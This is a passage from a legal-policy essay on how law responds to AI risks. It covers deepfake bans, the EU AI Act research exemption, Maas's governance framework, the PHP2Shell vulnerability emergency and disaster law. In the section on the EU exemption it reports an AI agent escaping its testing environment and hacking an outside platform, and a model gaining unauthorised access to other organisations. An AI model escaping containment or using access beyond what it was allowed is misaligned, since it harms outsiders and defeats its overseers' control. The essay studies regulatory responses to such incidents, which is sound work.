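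Technical fixes have the same flaw. Early deepfake detection software looked for faces that did not blink or had badly rendered teeth, but new techniques fixed both faults within a few months. Legislators who rely on detection enter an arms race that the law is unlikely to win.

The larger danger, in their account, is that people stop believing any recording. A politician caught on genuine video could then dismiss it as fake, an advantage called the "liar's dividend". Detection might help a viewer who believes a fake, but it does much less for someone who no longer trusts anything. In the terms of the 2018 paper, the bans address one hazard but not the vulnerability.

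This case against narrow rules is incomplete. Forged pornography seriously harms the person it depicts, so a ban is worthwhile even if it does nothing for public trust. Liu, Maas and colleagues also don't draft the broader rule that would work better. Their criticism applies best to legislators who pass a narrow ban and then consider the problem solved.

### Escaped agents and the EU's research exemption

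The EU now faces a dispute that can test the model. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a rival AI platform, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed in October that the European Commission's AI Office had sent both companies requests for information under the AI Act. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Formal investigations could open that month, and fines could reach 3 percent of annual sales.

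The new capability is that an agent can get out of a test and into other people's systems. The disruptive moment came when officials had to decide whether a research exemption covers a test that harmed outsiders. In the model, this is legal uncertainty, one of the problems that call for legal development.

The exemption could depend on the developer's purpose, in which case the incidents still count as research because the companies were running tests. Or it could depend on the effects, and end once an agent acts on a system whose owner never agreed to take part. The first reading protects ordinary experiments from heavy regulation. The second is easier to defend in these cases, because the companies chose to run the tests and the organisations their agents entered had no say in them.

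A clear decision by the Commission, a court or the EU's legislators would count as legal development. If the exemption holds and nobody changes it, the Act will stay in force but not cover the stage at which this harm occurred, and erosion could begin there. The deepfake bans also suggest avoiding a special rule for tests with internet access, because it would respond to the visible incident but miss an agent that got out by another route.

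The incidents only partly fit Maas's account of accidents. Testing is a safety measure, and here it caused harm, much as he warned safety measures could. But Perrow's theory concerns parts that fail without any aim, while an agent that escapes a test behaves more like an intruder. More slack in the system would give people time to notice the agent, but it would also give the agent time to look for another way out.

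### The case for many institutions

Maas extended the idea of legal disruption to international institutions in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), an open-access book from Oxford University Press. LawAI's abstract lists three kinds of change that governance has to deal with: changes in how people use AI and in the results, changes in international law, and political changes among the institutions that govern AI. The part on law keeps the categories of development, displacement and destruction but applies them to governance more broadly. Maas had already used this wider idea of "governance disruption" in his 2020 dissertation and in *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (2021). The shared categories suggest that the book continues the line of thought from the 2018 paper through the 2020 footnote.

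The philosopher's question of what to regulate comes first. Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, describes the answer as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating the social changes it causes. Maas separates AI into computing techniques, the capabilities they produce, the applications that use them, and the effects on behaviour and power. A regulator should then identify which of six types of problem it faces: ethical challenges, security threats, physical safety risks, structural changes, common benefits, or disruption of governance itself. The fourth type is close to structural AI risk, and the sixth covers AI that weakens the means of dealing with the other five.

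A technical definition can be a poor target for law. Maas notes in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'* that US officials revised their thresholds for a "supercomputer" six times in under a decade. The figure rose from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million in 2001. A rule about what people do with computers would not have needed these revisions, although it might have been harder to enforce than a numerical threshold.

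The rest of the book concerns institutions. AI already falls under many overlapping bodies and treaties, on subjects from human rights and trade to aviation and cybersecurity. Rayón-Viña reports that Maas considers this arrangement more realistic than one central authority and also sees advantages in it. Several institutions can try different responses, adapt as the technology changes, and make it harder for one interest group to capture the whole system. He wants policymakers to map these bodies, track whether they are drifting apart or merging, and then work on coordinating them. To those who doubt that international governance works at all, Maas replies that a regime can be effective without a single worldwide treaty, and that the political limits on governing technology have shifted before.

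Rayón-Viña praises the framework but doubts many public administrations have the analytical skill and coordination across sectors that it requires. Maas suggests networks of experts could help, but she says the book explains too little about who would fund and oversee them. She also thinks it neglects conflicts of power, because it does not explain in enough detail who would gain or lose from each reform, or why those who profit from secrecy and speed would accept limits.

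Both are strong objections to plural institutions. A ministry with three AI specialists can follow one international body more easily than ten, and a powerful state can choose whichever forum suits it. But a central authority would not end the conflict over power, because it would give the strongest states and companies a single institution to capture. Governments would also have to agree to create it first. Maas's preference is therefore reasonable as long as weaker states get help with staff and expertise, which is the part Rayón-Viña finds underdeveloped.

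His 2018 article suggests a further condition. Extra safety devices can cause accidents in systems that are complex and tightly coupled. Overlapping institutions are complex, but most act slowly and separately, so one can fail without bringing down the rest. For instance, if the research exemption shields the escaped agents from the AI Act, a court might still hear a claim under other law. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a Hugging Face lawsuit. This protection weakens if every institution depends on the same source of information. In this case, the AI Office began with documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to disclose, and found them insufficient.

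## Disaster law tested on the PHP emergency of October 2026

While Maas studied what AI does to law, Lauta has mainly studied how law deals with disasters. Disaster law covers preventing, preparing for, responding to and recovering from disasters, and who is responsible for the losses. It includes rules on building codes, evacuation orders and compensation claims. Hopkins noted in *Book Review*, which assesses Lauta's main book on the subject, that the field is so young that some people doubt it exists. The PHP emergency of October 2026 offers a way to test how much disaster law could help with risks from AI.

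### How disasters became legal questions

People long explained disasters as acts of God or nature, which left nobody to hold responsible. Historians often treat the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 as the turning point. In *Disaster Law* (2014), Lauta described how people now blame earthquake damage not only on the tremors but also on poor building standards, a bad response or miscommunication. Particular people are responsible for building standards, emergency response and communication, so survivors can ask who failed.

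This view also changed the law of emergencies. Lawyers used to separate normal times from emergencies, in which governments could set aside democracy and rights out of necessity. Lauta argued that this separation breaks down once legislatures regulate disasters in advance, as they do other recurring problems. Before a disaster, law sets standards for construction and land use. During one, it determines who may give orders and who must help. Afterwards, courts and inquiries allocate blame and compensation. In *Disasters and Responsibility* (2018), Lauta argued that legal conflict after a disaster is inevitable now that people see disasters as political and moral events.

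Blame can have bad side effects. In *Dysfunction and Disruption* (2017), Lauta points to the many criminal cases that now follow disasters and a debate among legal scholars about the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed more than 300 people. An Italian court convicted seven experts and officials of manslaughter for playing down the danger beforehand, although appeal judges later acquitted all but one. Several of the scholars thought law was ill-equipped to handle the dilemmas in the case. An official who could go to prison for reassuring the public has a reason to warn of every possible danger, and people stop listening to warnings that keep proving false.

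### Two flaws and a leak

PHP is a free programming language that runs on about 70 percent of websites, including those built with WordPress. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The security firm Wiz, quoted in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026), said that every PHP version from the past decade had at least one of the flaws.

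Both flaws are mistakes in how PHP handles memory. In the first, a request reaches PHP's memory limit while PHP is still preparing some data, and PHP later treats the half-prepared data as valid. In the second, an error leaves behind a reference to memory that belonged to an earlier request, and a later request can then use that reference.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem from PHP's first outside security audit in years. Someone suggested how an attacker might exploit it, but nobody found a working method. The security team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software, making servers easier to crash, or forcing changes on many outside extensions. The team was small and decided by consensus, so work stalled and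 restarted for months. The Foundation, the nonprofit that supports PHP's development, calls the delay "a structural failure".

In August 2026, AI-assisted research made the danger clear. Calif, a security firm that had begun auditing PHP twelve days earlier, reported a way to run code on a server, and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day. Wiz's researchers, who also reported attacks, wrote that proving the flaws exploitable was "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and that advanced AI models had substantially lowered the barrier. The repair took about ten weeks. The plan was to give the fix to the largest web hosts secretly before releasing it to the public.

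The flaws stayed secret until two days before the planned release date. Constantin (2026) recounted in *A structural failure* that their identification numbers began to spread online on 20 October, with an exaggerated severity score. About five hours later, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. The Foundation moved the release forward by a day, but Chainguard, a software distributor with early access, published the fix even earlier. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the Foundation complained attackers could now study the fix while most users were waiting for it.

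Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reports that Japanese banks were among those companies. EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down supporting services until it could patch them safely.

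The known damage was much smaller than people had feared. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Four days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, which a researcher had configured to make the attack easier. Reports of real break-ins followed. On 28 October Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had confirmed attacks and given federal agencies until the next day to install the fix. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, added that one security firm had counted at least six successful exploitations, and that another alleged a Chinese campaign against servers affiliated with the US government.

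By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the cybersecurity industry had overreacted. The low toll does not settle that question, because the precautions may have kept it low. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits the low toll to both the secret distribution of the fix and the difficulty of the attack, and thinks the next flaw may be easier to exploit. Site owners also had to decide how to respond on 21 October, when they knew that a video of a working attack was circulating but not how hard the attack would be to reproduce.

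### Who owed what to whom

The terms in Liu, Lauta and Maas's 2018 paper fit the PHP emergency fairly well, but applying them to it is an extension of the paper, which came out eight years earlier.

| | In the PHP case | Who could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Attackers with a working method, which AI makes easier to develop | AI developers and law enforcement |
| Vulnerability | The two flaws, and an overstretched team that could not agree on a repair | The PHP Foundation, and the companies and governments able to fund it |
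| Exposure | Unpatched PHP servers that anyone on the internet can reach | Hosting companies and site owners |

AI affected the response as well as the hazard. It helped researchers assess how serious the flaws were, which allowed the maintainers to repair them, but it also gave the maintainers more work. By the release date they had published 15 security flaws since 1 July and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. So many reports can make a small team slower to recognise the few that matter.

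A disaster-law analysis would begin with the two years before the emergency. Negligence usually depends on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm, and in 2024 nobody had a working attack. Each repair also had drawbacks. A negligence claim against the Foundation would therefore be weak, and heavy liability could discourage people from maintaining software they give away. The companies that earn money from PHP are better placed to carry a duty of prevention, because they control the servers and can pay for maintenance. Whittaker notes that big technology companies do not pay or donate in proportion to their use. Governments could have a duty to inspect, as they do with bridges. Germany's publicly funded Sovereign Tech Agency already did some of this when it paid for the 2024 audit.

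A legal duty to update software would reduce exposure. The October fixes covered only PHP 8.2 and later, and Greig cites an estimate by the security firm Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable systems may never get a patch. Another analysis found that at least 758,000 of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, about 15 percent, disclosed a version that no longer receives updates. A law could require owners to stop using such versions, much as laws bar people from living in condemned buildings. In many cases the duty would have to fall on hosting companies, because the owner of a small shop may not know that its website uses PHP.

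Warnings are harder to regulate. Officials should warn people about a flood as early and as widely as they can, since the warning will not make the flood worse. But attackers could learn where to look from a public warning about PHP. The duty to warn therefore needs a secret stage, in which the largest hosts receive the fix, followed by public notice. In October the secrecy depended on many organisations cooperating, and a law could penalise anyone who broke it. Secrecy also harms site owners who are attacked before they learn of the danger. Whittaker reports that Amazon found signs of exploitation before the public release, so some attackers knew about the flaws when most site owners did not. A sensible rule would end the secret stage once there is good evidence of attacks, even if the fix is not ready for everyone.

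An emergency creates a duty to explain what went wrong. The Foundation published a frank account on the day of the release, but Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions about the broken embargo. An independent inquiry with legal powers could have required answers from both. It could also have tracked the repairs, which were unfinished. In November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP had fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell.

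### Whether international disaster rules cover AI

The UN's main disaster agreement is the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, adopted by states in March 2015 and running until 2030. It covers sudden and slow-onset disasters caused by natural, human-made or technological hazards. AI harms can fall within that scope, although the framework does not single out AI. It is voluntary, so a state that ignores AI in its disaster planning breaks no legal obligation under it.

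The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed draft articles on protecting people in disasters in 2016. They define a disaster by its effects, as a calamitous event or series of events that seriously disrupts society through widespread death, great suffering, mass displacement or large-scale damage. A cyberattack by an AI system that cut off power and killed thousands of people would qualify. The PHP emergency would not, because the harm stayed small. A slow loss of public trust would probably not qualify either, because it is hard to identify a calamitous event.

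Under the draft articles, states must also reduce the risk of disasters, including through legislation. This duty is the most useful part for governing AI because it applies before anyone has died. The articles are not binding, but in December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to turn them into a treaty by the end of 2027. Negotiators could still make clear that the duty covers risks from software and AI.

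Planning for the most extreme cases is at an earlier stage. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster agency, describes a 2023 briefing note in which the agency and its scientific partners called for a better understanding of extreme scenarios. The review also describes the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which brings such risks into national disaster planning and explicitly includes intentional and accidental threats from emerging technologies. The act gives American disaster planners a clearer reason to consider AI than the Sendai Framework does, though Sundaram and Mani find it unclear how legislators chose the hazards it lists.

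### Where disaster law runs out

Emergency rules apply only once somebody notices an emergency. The emergency can be a slow one, since Lauta's working definition of disaster in *Dysfunction and Disruption* includes "processes" as well as events, and governments already plan for droughts. But officials can declare a drought from rainfall figures, whereas Kasirzadeh's monitoring bodies have no comparable threshold. In the PHP case, the maintainers struggled with the repair for months without public alarm, but governments took sites offline within a day of the leak.

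Private companies also hold much of the information that officials need, as the EU's AI Office found with the escaped agents. For ten weeks in 2026, a small group of firms and maintainers knew how to attack software used by most websites. Most of them handled the knowledge responsibly, but public safety should not depend on that. States could require confidential reports of such discoveries. But foreign spies would want the resulting collection of unrepaired flaws, and the state holding it might be tempted to leave some unrepaired for its own use, as the 2018 paper warned.

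Much of disaster law assumes that people will recover. Under the draft articles, a state that cannot cope should seek help from others, but that would be little use if a catastrophe struck every state at once. Compensation can fail even in a smaller catastrophe, because a company can't pay for damage far greater than its assets. The prospect of a lawsuit therefore gives it too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes, and after human extinction there would be no court to sue in. For existential risk, the useful parts of disaster law are the duties to prevent and prepare.

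A government with emergency powers to order websites or data centres offline might stop an attack, but it could also use those powers against journalists or the opposition. Lauta describes emergencies becoming part of ordinary law, which lets courts review what officials do but also risks making exceptional powers permanent. A flood emergency can end when the water recedes, whereas the threat from AI-assisted attacks may continue for years. Any such power should therefore expire after a short period unless the legislature renews it.

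### Acting on the source

Disaster law had to concentrate on buildings and people because earthquakes have no maker to regulate. Governments can directly regulate the identifiable companies that make advanced AI, and they have good reason to, because better defences may not be enough. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access.

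Several US states have started to regulate AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour reporting deadline from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. These laws address the information problem better than disaster law does. They will do less to limit the hazard if a company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. They focus on developers' own safety incidents, so they would probably not have required anyone to report the PHP flaws.

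In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. It holds that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious and possibly irreversible harm. They argue that this principle and the human right to life together oblige states to act against the risk of extinction from AI, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is.

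The argument suits existential risk because it does not require a disaster to have happened first. Its weakest step is the claim that precaution is part of general international law, since states and courts disagree on whether it is binding outside particular treaties. Even if it is, the duty to regulate does not settle what the rules should be. Precaution can also count both for and against the same rule. A strict limit on AI models that can attack software might have kept the PHP method from criminals, but it might also have delayed the audit that led to the repair and left the flaw for someone else to find.

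Restricting a model and repairing software can go together. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. In the 2018 paper's terms, the restriction limited the hazard and the repairs reduced vulnerability. The PHP Foundation also had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it was reports from Calif and OpenAI in August that made the flaws its top priority.

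How well this combination works depends on timing. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, about two months after announcing the restriction, with safeguards that redirected some requests to a weaker model. The PHP repair took about ten weeks even after it became the Foundation's top priority, and installing it everywhere will take much longer. A regulator could tie the length of a restriction to progress in repairing the most widely used software. But it could not wait for every system if about half of the vulnerable PHP systems will never be patched.
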